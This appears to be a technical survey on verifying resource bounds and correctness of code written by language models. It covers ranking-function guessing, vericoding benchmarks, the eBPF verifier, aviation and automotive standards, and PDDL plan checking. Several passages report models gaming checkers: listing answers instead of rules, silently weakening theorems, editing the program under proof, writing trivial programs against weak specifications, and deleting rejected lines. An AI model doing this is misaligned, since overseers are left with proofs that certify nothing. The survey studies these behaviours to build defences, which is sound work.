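A stricter checker can eliminate a particular shortcut. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes puzzles in which a model has to find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, sometimes listed the answer for each train instead of finding a rule, and the checker accepted this. In controlled training runs, the shortcut disappeared when the checker also tested the output on a logically equivalent version of the puzzle.

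Rewarding incorrect programs during training doesn't always do measurable damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests per task. Roughly half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones had real bugs. After 400 training steps, the copies differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks, and wrongly rewarded programs had not become more common. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the bugs were ordinary mistakes rather than tricks, so larger models and longer training may give different results.

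The type of error a checker makes matters as well as how often it makes one. Random errors tend to average out over training, but a checker with a fixed flaw rewards the same wrong program every time. In a simple controlled task, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that different patterns of error could delay learning, stop it early or make it collapse, and that the overall error rate poorly predicted which would happen.

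A bound checker can have a consistent flaw even if its method is sound. Before Dall'Olio corrected CrossCheck's handling of static variables, a generator trained on its verdicts could have earned a reward each time it wrote a loop that CrossCheck falsely certified. If training rewarded any program with a reported bound, the generator could also invent a loop bound, which CrossCheck would treat as an assumption. The reward should therefore require a certificate.

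Developers can look for such flaws before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means running it on many generated outputs to find wrong ones that it accepts. Asking a language model to confirm the repairs is less reliable. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language-model judge labelled known exploits as blocked by new tests, but 30 of the 61 labels that could be checked by running the code were wrong.

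## Can a language model supply the proof that its program keeps the bound?

A language model can often supply the part of a proof that takes insight, such as an invariant or a ranking function, and leave a sound tool to check it. In this approach, known as guess and check, a wrong guess wastes time but never produces a false bound, because the tool refutes the guess or fails to prove it. Models already do this well for proofs that a loop ends, but there is much less evidence on proofs of a resource bound.

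### A wrong guess and its correction

*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works through this loop, in which x and y can start at any whole number:

```c
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

Once y is above zero, x falls on every pass, so the loop must end. But if y starts below zero, x grows at first. A search for linear ranking functions finds nothing, because no function of the form a·x + b·y + c works. Each pass lowers such a function by a·y − b, which has to be positive for every y, so a must be 0 and b must be negative. The function is then negative for large y, even if x is still positive and the loop continues.

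Li and colleagues' tool, RAINFALL, also accepts ranking functions with several phases. A two-phase ranking function is a pair (f, g). On each pass, one of two things must be true:

- f is at least zero before the pass, and the pass lowers it.
- f is negative before and after the pass, while g is at least zero before the pass, and the pass lowers g.

Suppose the model proposes (−y, x − 2). RAINFALL adds this guess to the program as assertions and passes the result to UAutomizer, an established verifier. UAutomizer finds a counterexample where x and y are both 1. The loop body runs, but −y and x − 2 are both −1, and at least one of them must be zero or more. The model receives this counterexample and proposes (−y, x) instead, which works. If y is zero or less, −y is at least zero and falls by one. If y is positive, −y stays negative, and x is positive and falls by y.

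This proves that the loop ends, but not how soon. Starting from x = 1 and y = −10, the loop makes 22 passes. The pair (−y, x) doesn't give that number, because x climbs to 56 before it starts to fall, and the pair doesn't limit how far x can climb. A model could guess a loop bound instead. If x starts above zero, the loop makes at most x + 2·|y| + 1 passes, where x and y are the starting values. Here that is exactly 22. To confirm the bound, a checker needs a further invariant, for example that x + y(y − 1)/2 never changes. Tools that handle only linear formulas can't express that invariant.

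Li and colleagues also leave integer overflow to a separate check. The check matters for this loop because if y starts at −100,000, x grows past five billion, which is too large for a 32-bit integer. A guarantee for the real program would need a limit on the starting values.

### How often the guesses succeed

Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on 358 single-loop C programs, all of which terminate. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of them. UAutomizer alone proved it for 283, and PROTON, the winner of the termination category in a 2026 verification competition, proved it for 311. PROTON and RAINFALL together proved it for 346. The model's first answer was enough for 302 of RAINFALL's 333 programs, and the other 31 needed corrections.

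On a subset of 170 programs, RAINFALL left nine unproved. In three of these, the model's ranking function was right, but the checker, UAutomizer, did not finish within its 60-second limit. GPT-5.5 solved 163 programs in this subset at about nine cents each, and DeepSeek solved 161 at about one and a half cents each. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the programs in training, since they are public.

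*LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes LIFT, a system that prompts a language model for loop bounds instead of ranking functions. A formal checker tests each bound, and LIFT uses failed checks to give the model specific feedback. LIFT proved termination for 152 of 171 programs, and for 140 of 170 when Li and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek and their own limits.

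A loop bound is more useful than a termination proof for limiting resource use. A checker can add a counter to the loop, prove that the counter never exceeds the guessed bound, and multiply that bound by the resources one pass uses. But LIFT's score counts the programs it proved to terminate, and any valid bound proves termination, however loose it is, so the score doesn't show how many of LIFT's bounds would fit a realistic resource limit.

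### Correct answers without valid proofs

Models are better at judging whether a program ends than at proving their answer. On the 2,328 competition programs that Sultan and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 0.98 for programs that always end and 0.97 for programs that can run forever, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. A model that answered that a program could run forever also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states and steps with a cycle that describes an endless run. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, UAutomizer accepted its witness only 41.4% of the time. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so the problem was the content of the witnesses.

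This test doesn't measure how well models prove termination, because a model that answered "terminates" did not have to prove it. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may supply better witnesses.

A checker can't use a verdict without a proof, because it can't tell whether the verdict is right. Sultan and colleagues reduced wrong verdicts by asking for ten answers and recording "unknown" unless all ten agreed. This raised the competition score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, from 225 to 2,895. Agreement still doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because ten answers can share the same mistake. A valid witness is very useful for repair, because it shows that the program is wrong and not just hard to prove correct.

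Models can also help to find a program's slowest inputs. Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, trained WARP, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write a formula that describes these inputs. For a quicksort of three numbers a, b and c, the formula is a ≤ b ≤ c, so the slowest input is a list that is already sorted.

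Symbolic execution, the method behind Compas, can find such formulas only for small inputs. Koh and colleagues estimate that a quicksort of 30 numbers has about a billion paths. WARP is given the formulas for several small sizes and writes the one for a larger size. A solver checks whether its formula is equivalent to the known answer. The test has 671 tasks from 20 Java programs, with sizes up to 30. Koh and colleagues report that WARP did better than other models of its size and some much larger ones.

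If the program exceeds the bound on a slow input, the checker can reject the program at once, without a long search for a proof. Staying within the bound on that input doesn't prove that the bound holds for every input.

### Programs with proofs of correctness

Most research on models that write verified programs concerns what the program computes. The specification consists of a precondition, which is what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which is what must be true of its result. For a sorting program, the postcondition might be that the result is in order and contains the same elements as the input.

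In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models specifications like this one and asked for a program with a proof. The models wrote in Dafny and Verus, which pass routine proof steps to an automatic solver, and in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. They usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages between attempts.

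| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Models rarely had trouble writing the program. Most failures were in the proof, and longer programs failed more often. The last column shows the result of trying all nine models, which is reasonable when a checker decides which answer to keep.

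Models have improved in the year since these results. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that AI agents have proved every theorem in VeriContest, another benchmark for verified code. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. The paper comes from a team that verifies code for customers and so has a commercial interest in the result, but Lean checked every proof. The team doesn't yet know how well the result will carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

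In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a researcher describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about four days. The researcher had earlier spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. The model had that older proof to imitate, and the researcher explained the reasoning in words when the model got stuck.

Proofs about existing large systems are harder. The original proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel matches its specification took about 20 person-years. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on steps from this proof. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems held out from training; the previous best was 27.06%, on a different set of 340. In both cases people had already planned the proof and broken it into theorems for the model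 to prove, and Zhang and colleagues also gave their model the relevant definitions and earlier results.

Models do much worse without training or feedback. Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, gave six freely downloadable models one attempt at each of 100 theorems from real projects. Coq accepted 21 of the 600 proofs, 12 of them from Gemma 4. No model proved a theorem that had a long human proof.

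### Proofs of cost

None of this bounds a program's running time. Dafny does normally require a proof that every loop and every recursive function ends, but as in a total language, the program may still take far too long. This function is an example:

```dafny
function Ack(m: nat, n: nat): nat
  decreases m, n
{
  if m == 0 then n + 1
  else if n == 0 then Ack(m - 1, 1)
  else Ack(m - 1, Ack(m, n - 1))
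}
```

Dafny accepts that the Ackermann function, Ack(m, n), terminates, because every recursive call either lowers m or keeps m the same and lowers n. But Ack(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and the function can reach that number only by adding one at a time, so no computer will ever finish the call.

In Lean, two functions that return the same result for every input are equal, so any theorem about a fast sorting function also holds for a slow one. To prove a time bound, someone has to describe the program as a series of steps or make it count its own steps.

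Dafny can do this with a ghost variable, which exists only in the proof and takes no time when the program runs. Here is the search for a free slot from the first section, with a counter called `steps`:

```dafny
method FirstFree(taken: array<bool>)
    returns (i: nat, ghost steps: nat)
  ensures steps <= taken.Length
{
  i := 0;
  steps := 0;
  while i < taken.Length && taken[i]
    invariant steps == i && i <= taken.Length
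    decreases taken.Length - i
  {
    i := i + 1;
    steps := steps + 1;
  }
}
```

The postcondition, on the line that starts with `ensures`, is that the loop makes at most one pass per slot. The invariant is the part a model would have to guess.

Experts have proved bounds like this for years. *Formalization of security* (2026) surveys some of their work, including a method by Arthur Charguéraud and François Pottier that uses time credits, which work much like the stored potential in amortised analysis. Each program step uses one credit, and the precondition states how many credits the caller must supply.

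Some work in Lean is less complete than Dall'Olio's proof of the cost rules. *Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (2025) lets programmers attach a budget to a Lean function and prove a bound as a separate theorem. But the automatic checks use a different measure, based on the size of the code after Lean has processed it, and the paper doesn't claim that this measure stays below the proved bound. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) checks much of its mathematics in Lean, but not the running times, which are the paper's subject.

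Researchers have begun to ask language models to prove resource bounds. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) has models propose evolutionary algorithms and prove runtime bounds for them in Lean. For evolutionary algorithms, runtime usually means the number of candidate solutions tried, so these bounds still have to be converted into bounds on a program's steps. *PROVE-RT* (2026) uses models to write theorem-prover scripts for real-time systems. But neither the vericoding tasks nor the seL4 theorems include a limit on running time, and no benchmark of similar size seems to test models on proving one. Good results on correctness proofs are a reason for optimism, because the counter in `FirstFree` turns a resource bound into an ordinary postcondition, but they don't show how often a model would find the invariants needed to prove a tight bound.

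### Proofs that pass and mean nothing

A checker can accept a proof that is valid but useless. A model that could edit all of `FirstFree` could make the proof easier in several ways:

- It could add the precondition `taken.Length <= 10`. The bound would be true, but it wouldn't cover a table of 1,000 slots.
- It could add a precondition that no input satisfies, such as `taken.Length < 0`. Every postcondition would then hold, because the method could never run.
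- It could change the postcondition to `steps <= taken.Length + 1000000000000`, which is true but too high to matter.
- It could write `assume false` in the body. Dafny would then accept any claim about what follows, because anything follows from a false statement.
- It could leave out the line that adds one to `steps` and adjust the invariant. The counter would stay at zero, and Dafny would accept a bound of zero passes.

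A model can make a proof easier by changing the theorem or the program. The researcher who had Claude write the compiler proof warns that models can "silently weaken theorem statements" to make them easier to prove. Li and colleagues found that a model sometimes changed the program. In their example, it replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`, which made x alone a valid ranking function for the changed loop but not for the original.

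Even if the model changes nothing, the specification may be too weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny programs and rewarded it when they passed the verifier. Its average reward on new tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan then looked at some of the programs. For a puzzle about packing cowbells into boxes, the postcondition only required a result of at least zero, and the model's whole program was `result := 0`.

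In another task, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model just called it. That makes the task a poor test of the model, but a customer would still get a correct program, whereas the cowbell program meets its specification but is useless.

Tan closely examined the answers to only five tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from weak specifications. To measure this better, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark and kept the 1,149 with reasonably faithful, nontrivial specifications. When the same one-attempt training was run on these tasks, the reward peaked at 24.7% of the maximum and then fell to 9.7%. A larger model, given up to four attempts per task and the verifier's error messages, solved 5.4% of tasks at the start of training and improved to 31.1%.

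Bursuc and colleagues provide the best measurement of how common weak specifications are. They inspected five successful answers for each language and each source of tasks. About 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that was badly translated from another language. So almost a quarter of these programs were verified against a specification other than the intended one. The person or tool that wrote or translated the specification introduced most of these errors. The sample is small and contains no resource bounds.

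### Keeping the proof honest

The most important defence is to have someone other than the generator write the specification, including the preconditions, postconditions and budget. A tool then has to confirm that the generator hasn't changed it. The same tool should insert the lines that count steps, because the generator could leave some steps uncounted.

RAINFALL applies this idea to the program. The model may write only in four marked places, and the tool compares everything else with the original. The tool next checks that the model has asserted every condition a ranking function needs, and UAutomizer then checks whether the assertions are true. Over the 170 programs in the subset, these checks reported 3 changes to the program, 16 incomplete sets of assertions and 5 sets that UAutomizer did not accept. A tool that checked only whether the assertions were true could have accepted some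 of the 16 incomplete sets.

Preconditions need their own check. In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) proposed proof-carrying code completions, which apply Necula's idea to code from a language model. The user, not the model, picks a safety property from a list, and the system turns it into preconditions on every function that can do damage, such as one that opens a file.

In a single case study, GPT-4 had to add a file name to a folder's path. Its ordinary Python version would have accepted the name `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the folder. Its Dafny version passed the verifier on the first attempt, but GPT-4 had added preconditions that rule out such names, and the function's caller has to make sure those preconditions hold.

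To test whether the preconditions contradicted each other, Kamran and colleagues added the line `assert false` to the method. If Dafny can prove that line, no input reaches it, and the method's proof is worthless. This test catches the impossible precondition `taken.Length < 0` but not the narrow one, `taken.Length <= 10`. To catch the narrow one, someone has to compare it with the inputs the program will really receive, or require the calling code to prove that it always meets the precondition.

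Added assumptions are easier to find, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one that stands for a missing proof. Dall'Olio reports that his theorems depend on at most the three standard axioms of Lean's logic, and the VeriContest proofs pass the same test. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* has 472 generated theorems that Lean confirms by running compiled code, so their proofs also require trusting Lean's compiler. The list can't include assumptions made outside Lean, such as Dall'Olio's assumption that one unit of cost takes one unit of time.

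None of these checks can establish whether a postcondition is strong enough. One simple test is to submit programs that ought to fail, such as one that always returns zero, and see whether the checker accepts them. This would have exposed the weak postcondition in the cowbell task. Resource bounds are easier to judge. "At most 1,000 passes for any table of up to 1,000 slots" is one short sentence that a person can compare with the budget in a few seconds, while it is much harder to see whether a page of logic fully describes the cowbell-packing problem.

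## Where is code already refused unless its bounds can be checked?

The Linux kernel refuses an eBPF program unless its verifier can establish that the program ends, stays within a small stack and accesses only permitted memory. eBPF programs run inside the kernel, where one bad memory access can crash the machine. The verifier applies the same checks whether a person or a language model wrote the program, so eBPF is probably the best practical evidence of the benefits and drawbacks of a generation-time check. Safety standards for aircraft and cars call for similar bounds, but rely more on engineers and auditors to check them.

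### How the eBPF verifier works

Administrators use eBPF to add small programs to a running kernel, for example to block unwanted network traffic or measure how long disk reads take. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) dates eBPF's introduction to kernel 3.18, in December 2014. An administrator loads a program and attaches it to an event, such as the arrival of a packet. The kernel's verifier checks the program as it loads, and the kernel then compiles it to native machine code.

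Programmers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust. A compiler turns them into bytecode, a sequence of simple instructions, which the verifier then checks. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the verifier starts at the first instruction, follows the possible paths, and tracks the range of values each register could hold. Suppose a program reads one byte of a packet into a register. The register then holds a value from 0 to 255, and multiplying it by 14 raises the maximum to 3,570. If the program tests whether the value is above 8, the verifier continues with a minimum of 9 on one branch and a maximum of 8 on the other.

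The verifier uses these ranges to check memory accesses. Before a program reads the first 14 bytes of a packet, it must test that the packet is at least that long. The verifier rejects a program that lacks this test, even if every packet on the network is longer.

Following every path separately would take too long, so the verifier saves states it has already accepted. If it has accepted the rest of a program for values from 0 to 255 and another path reaches the same instruction with values from 9 to 255, it stops checking the second path.

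The verifier also limits the size of the program and its own work. The main limits come from the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*:

- The verifier processes at most 1 million instructions over all paths, so an instruction on three separately checked paths counts three times.
- A program from a user without special privileges can have at most 4,096 instructions.
- A program can use at most 512 bytes of stack.

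The verifier also limits nested calls, successive branches and saved states. The documentation says the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it.

### Loops in eBPF

At first the kernel banned loops in eBPF. According to LWN, a news site about Linux development, version 5.3 allowed bounded loops in 2019, and the verifier checks them by simulating their execution. Because it follows each loop until it ends, it doesn't need a ranking function, but every pass counts toward the million-instruction limit. A 12-instruction loop with 1,000 passes uses 12,000 instructions. Inside an outer loop with 100 passes, it uses 1.2 million, so the verifier rejects the program. The ranking function 1,000 − i would bound the inner loop with one subtraction.

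*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) describes work on checking ordinary bounded loops without simulating each pass. Until that is ready, programmers have to rewrite long loops in special forms. One is the kernel function `bpf_loop`, which calls a given function up to about 8 million times (eBPF Docs, *Helper function bpf_loop*). Another is an iterator, available since version 6.4, which supplies the loop's counter. With the iterator, the verifier has to check only two states, however many passes the loop makes, according to eBPF Docs.

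The eBPF verifier's limit of 1 million instructions applies to its own work, not to the running program. If `bpf_loop` calls a function of 100 instructions 8 million times, the program executes 800 million instructions. The verifier also doesn't add up the time taken by the kernel functions that eBPF programs call. Acceptance therefore establishes that a program ends and that its stack use is bounded, but it doesn't give a useful time bound. Guaranteeing that the program meets a deadline would still need a worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis.

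### Unsafe programs that the verifier accepted

The guarantee holds only if the verifier is sound, and researchers have repeatedly found errors in it. *BeePL* (Priya, Besson and colleagues, 2025) describes one from 2021. A program tests that a 64-bit number is not zero, then divides by its lower 32 bits. The number 2<sup>36</sup> passes the test, but its lower 32 bits are all zero. The verifier accepted such programs because it didn't account for the loss of the upper 32 bits.

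Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* that the steady stream of reports of verifier bugs shows a bug-free verifier is hard to achieve. They describe eBPF's safety model as non-adversarial, meaning it protects the kernel from mistakes by trusted administrators but doesn't try to stop attackers. The kernel and the major Linux distributions have moved away from letting ordinary users load eBPF programs.

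This weakens the argument that nobody needs to trust the generator. The verifier should catch most of a language model's unintentional mistakes, but a model trained on the verifier's decisions might learn to exploit errors in the verifier.

### The cost of rejecting safe programs

Jia and colleagues searched the histories of three eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, for changes that programmers made because of the verifier. They found 72, and in every case the original program was safe. They sorted the workarounds as follows:

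| What programmers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Changed the source so that the compiler produced bytecode the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Rewrote code to help the verifier keep track of values | 15 |
| Avoided a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote a standard function | 1 |

The counts add up to 74, perhaps because the discussion includes two cases from other projects. One is BMC, which speeds up the widely used cache Memcached by answering some requests inside the kernel. In principle it needed only two eBPF programs, one for incoming and one for outgoing traffic, but its developers had to split them into seven. They also had to cap the size of the data it handles, because a loop over a longer packet exceeded the verifier's limits.

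Jia and colleagues looked only for problems with the verifier, so their 72 cases don't show how often it rejects safe programs. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 reports from programmers' forums, code repositories and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections on one version of Linux. In 191 cases, the program had a bug. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the fix was a change to the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). This suggests that many rejections are justified, although these cases aren't a random sample of eBPF programs either.

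In one of the 44 cases, a program calculated a pointer into a network packet differently for each of two packet types, then checked that it pointed inside the packet, as the verifier requires. But the compiler merged the two calculations in a way that made the verifier treat the pointer as an ordinary number and reject the next read. The verifier reported the error "R5 invalid mem access 'scalar'" on a line that was correct.

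Such messages are little help in repairing a program. In 47% of the 235 rejections, the error code was EINVAL, which means only that something was invalid. The verifier also returns a log, but the log's final message is often nearly as vague. The most common final message appeared in 28 rejections with nine different causes. Zheng and colleagues found that earlier parts of the log, which record the verifier's state after each instruction, usually contain more useful information. Their tool, bpfix, searches those states for the point where they stop showing a fact the verifier needed, such as that a register holds a pointer.

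Most of the 191 real bugs concern memory, pointers and kernel resources, such as a missing check that a pointer is valid. Only 6 concern the stack, and none of the 12 categories covers loops that might not end. Most of what programmers learn from these rejections therefore has little to do with resource bounds.

### Language models and the verifier

*Kgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an early system that turns an English request into an eBPF program. GPT-4 writes the program, then adds conditions the program should satisfy. A symbolic execution tool checks these conditions, and the verifier checks that the program is safe. If either check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to three times by default.

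On 40 test requests, GPT-4 with a few examples wrote a correct program 30% of the time. Returning error messages raised this to 60%, but the rate of wrong programs that passed the checks also rose, from 2.5% to 7.5%. With the symbolic checks and more examples, Kgent wrote a correct program 80% of the time, and the rate of wrong programs that passed fell back to 2.5%. Since 2.5% is a single request, the changes in that rate are only suggestive.

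An example in *Kgent* shows how the conditions can be wrong. The user asks for the port numbers of each new network connection in the computer's normal byte order. The first program doesn't swap either port's bytes and fails the model's conditions, so the second program swaps both. But Linux stores only the remote port in network order, and the local port is already in the order the user wanted. The model's condition was wrong, so the second program prints the wrong local port. The verifier accepts this program because printing a wrong number is safe.

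GPT-4 is now an old model. In a more recent test, Zheng, Ji and colleagues gave three models 75 rejected programs to repair. A repair counted only if the verifier accepted it and it passed tests of its behaviour. The table shows results for one attempt, with either the verifier's raw log or bpfix's explanation.

| Model | Accepted by the verifier, raw log | Fully repaired, raw log | Accepted by the verifier, bpfix | Fully repaired, bpfix |
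|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 | 0 | 22 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 53 | 22 | 64 | 38 |
| GLM 5.2 | 64 | 28 | 69 | 38 |

The two larger models were good at satisfying the verifier. Working from the raw log, GLM 5.2 wrote a program that the verifier accepted for 64 of the 75 tasks, but only 28 of those programs were correct. A model can satisfy the verifier by deleting the rejected line, and only a test of the program's results would catch this. So the acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of whether a generator can work under such a requirement.

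A better explanation helped every model. A second attempt with feedback helped GLM 5.2 even more, and the model then repaired about two thirds of the tasks with either kind of message. Zheng and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models, which might do better.

### A language that rules out bad programs

Priya and colleagues designed BeePL, a small language for eBPF programs, so that its compiler catches many problems the verifier would otherwise have to find. For example, a kernel function that looks up a table entry may find nothing. In C, a programmer can forget to handle this case, but BeePL's compiler rejects any program that doesn't handle it.

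BeePL's only loop counts from one number to another, and the loop body can't mention any variable that appears in either limit. The number of passes is therefore fixed before the loop starts:

```
for (1 ... n, Up) { total := !total + 1 }
```

The body may change `total` but not `n`, so the loop must end, but `n` could be in the billions. BeePL doesn't check stack use at compile time. Someone who needs a time or stack bound would still have to limit `n` and analyse the compiled code.

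Some faults are hard to rule out in advance, so the compiler inserts checks that run with the program. For example, it replaces a division with code that returns zero if the divisor is zero, which prevents the 2021 fault. This makes the program safe, but zero may be the wrong answer.

BeePL's compiler produces C, and an extended version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, turns that C into eBPF bytecode. Priya and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) to check the proof for the new part of CompCert. The proofs about BeePL's type system exist only on paper, and the program that reads BeePL source code is unverified.

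A language model writing BeePL would not have to predict how the compiler and verifier interact, but its training data probably contains very little BeePL code.

### Replacing the verifier with Rust and a timer

Rex, by Jia and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and drops the verifier. Programmers write in the safe part of Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors, and Rex handles the remaining problems while the program runs. Rex has no limit on the number of instructions or branches.

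Rex checks a program's stack use in advance if it can. If the program has no recursion and no calls through pointers, the compiler adds up the stack use along each chain of calls. Otherwise, the compiler inserts a check before every call, and Rex stops the program if it has used more than 16 kilobytes of stack.

Rex stops programs that run too long, rather than proving that they end. A timer on each processor core regularly checks how long the current program has been running. If the program exceeds the limit Linux uses to detect a stalled processor, normally 21 seconds, Rex stops it, releases any locks or other kernel resources it holds, and removes it from the kernel. Rex waits if the program is inside a kernel function, and can't interrupt programs that are themselves handling a hardware interrupt.

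The programs are easier to write and still fast. Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC in 326 lines, down from 513. On eight cores, the new version handled 1.98 million requests per second, compared with 1.92 million for the original. Some operations are slower. For example, taking and releasing a lock takes about 50 nanoseconds longer.

In exchange, Rex relies on the correctness of the Rust compiler, which is much larger than the verifier. Rex also accepts programs with no time bound. Someone switching from eBPF to Rex would lose the partial information that eBPF gives about a program's worst case before it runs.

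### Aircraft, cars and spacecraft

Three well-known sets of rules for safety-critical software deal with the same questions. DO-178C (2011) is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. ISO 26262 covers electronic systems in road vehicles. The "Power of Ten" is ten coding rules that Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published in 2006 as advice for programmers, not as a certification standard.

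| Rules | Execution time | Memory | Loops | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | Program must end, but no limit in seconds | At most 512 bytes of stack | Must be bounded or use a special form | Not allowed |
| DO-178C | Source code review must cover the worst case | Review must cover stack and memory use | No general ban or limit | Developer's own design rules may exclude it |
| ISO 26262 | Developer must make an upper estimate | Developer must make an upper estimate | No general requirement for a proved bound | Recommends against it, most strongly at the two highest safety levels |
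| Power of Ten | No rule | No heap allocation after start-up | A tool must easily be able to prove a fixed upper bound | Not allowed |

Holzmann's loop rule is the closest to a generation-time check. A loop breaks the rule if a tool can't prove its bound, even if the loop always ends. For a loop over a linked list, Holzmann recommends adding an explicit limit and returning an error if the loop reaches it, much like the counter in the capped Collatz function. The rule exempts loops that are meant to run forever, such as a scheduler's main loop.

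DO-178C and ISO 26262 are less specific about method. An aircraft developer has to show that the software meets its timing requirements but can choose how, and a regulator judges the evidence. That evidence can come from careful measurement as well as sound static analysis, so a developer can meet either standard without producing a bound that a small checker could confirm.

### Tool qualification when the author is a model

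Each of these rules sets the same limits for code whether a person or a machine wrote it. DO-178C and ISO 26262 also regulate the tools that developers use, and a language model that writes code is such a tool.

Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard requires. Qualification means collecting evidence that the tool meets its own written requirements. The demands are strictest for a tool that could put an error into the most critical aircraft software, and lighter for an analyser that could only miss one. ISO 26262 similarly bases the need for qualification on whether a tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely the developer is to notice. If later checks would almost certainly catch any error, the tool needs no qualification.

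Qualifying a general language model as a code generator would be very hard. Someone would have to specify its output for every permitted request, show that it meets that specification, and repeat at least part of the work whenever the vendor changed the model. The practical alternative is to treat the model's code like a new programmer's and put it through every required review, test and analysis. The model then doesn't need to be qualified as a code generator.

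This amounts to pairing an untrusted generator with a small checker. If an automatic checker replaces an engineer's review of stack use or execution time, the checker needs qualification. A small checker with a proof, like Dall'Olio's, would be a far better candidate for qualification than the model. Using a second language model for that review would bring back the original difficulty, because the second model's mistakes could go unnoticed.

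Ordinary software standards still apply to a conventional program written by a model, because the finished program contains no learned part. Newer guidance on AI in vehicles and aircraft mostly addresses systems that do contain one. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components that run in a car, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper covers machine-learning applications in aviation.

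The main AI laws don't require resource bounds either. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, but it doesn't require a proved limit on execution time, memory or loop passes. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it sets no rules for the programs those models write. If a model writes the code for a car's brakes, the manufacturer needs an upper estimate of the code's execution time because ISO 26262 calls for one however the code was written.

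## How is a plan checked before it is carried out?

The eBPF verifier and the aircraft standards apply to programs. A written plan can go through the same kind of check, but only after someone has described in a formal language what each action requires and changes. The usual choice is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two files PDDL uses. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can hold and the available actions. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

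A state is everything that holds at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which say how it changes the state. Maria Fox and Derek Long added durations and numeric quantities in version 2.1 of the language, in 2003. This action moves a delivery robot from place a to place b:

```lisp
(:durative-action drive
  :parameters (?a ?b - place)
  :duration (= ?duration (minutes ?a ?b))
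  :condition (and (at start (robot-at ?a))
                  (at start (>= (battery) (+ 10 (energy ?a ?b))))
                  (over all (open ?a ?b)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (robot-at ?a)))
               (at start (decrease (battery) (energy ?a ?b)))
               (at end (robot-at ?b))))
```

The robot can set off only if it is at location a and its battery holds enough energy for the leg plus 10 watt-hours (Wh). The road must stay open for the whole drive. The model subtracts the leg's energy when the drive starts and places the robot at location b when it ends.

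### Replaying a delivery round

A validator simulates the plan from the initial state. It checks each action's preconditions, applies the action's effects, and finally checks that the goal holds. VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox described in 2004, does this for PDDL plans, including plans with durations and numeric resources.

Suppose the robot has a 100 Wh battery, visits a school and a clinic, and returns to its depot. The three legs of the trip need an estimated 18, 25 and 30 Wh. The operator adds a 20% margin to each estimate and wants at least 10 Wh in reserve at all times.

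| Leg | Estimate (Wh) | With margin (Wh) | Battery afterwards (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
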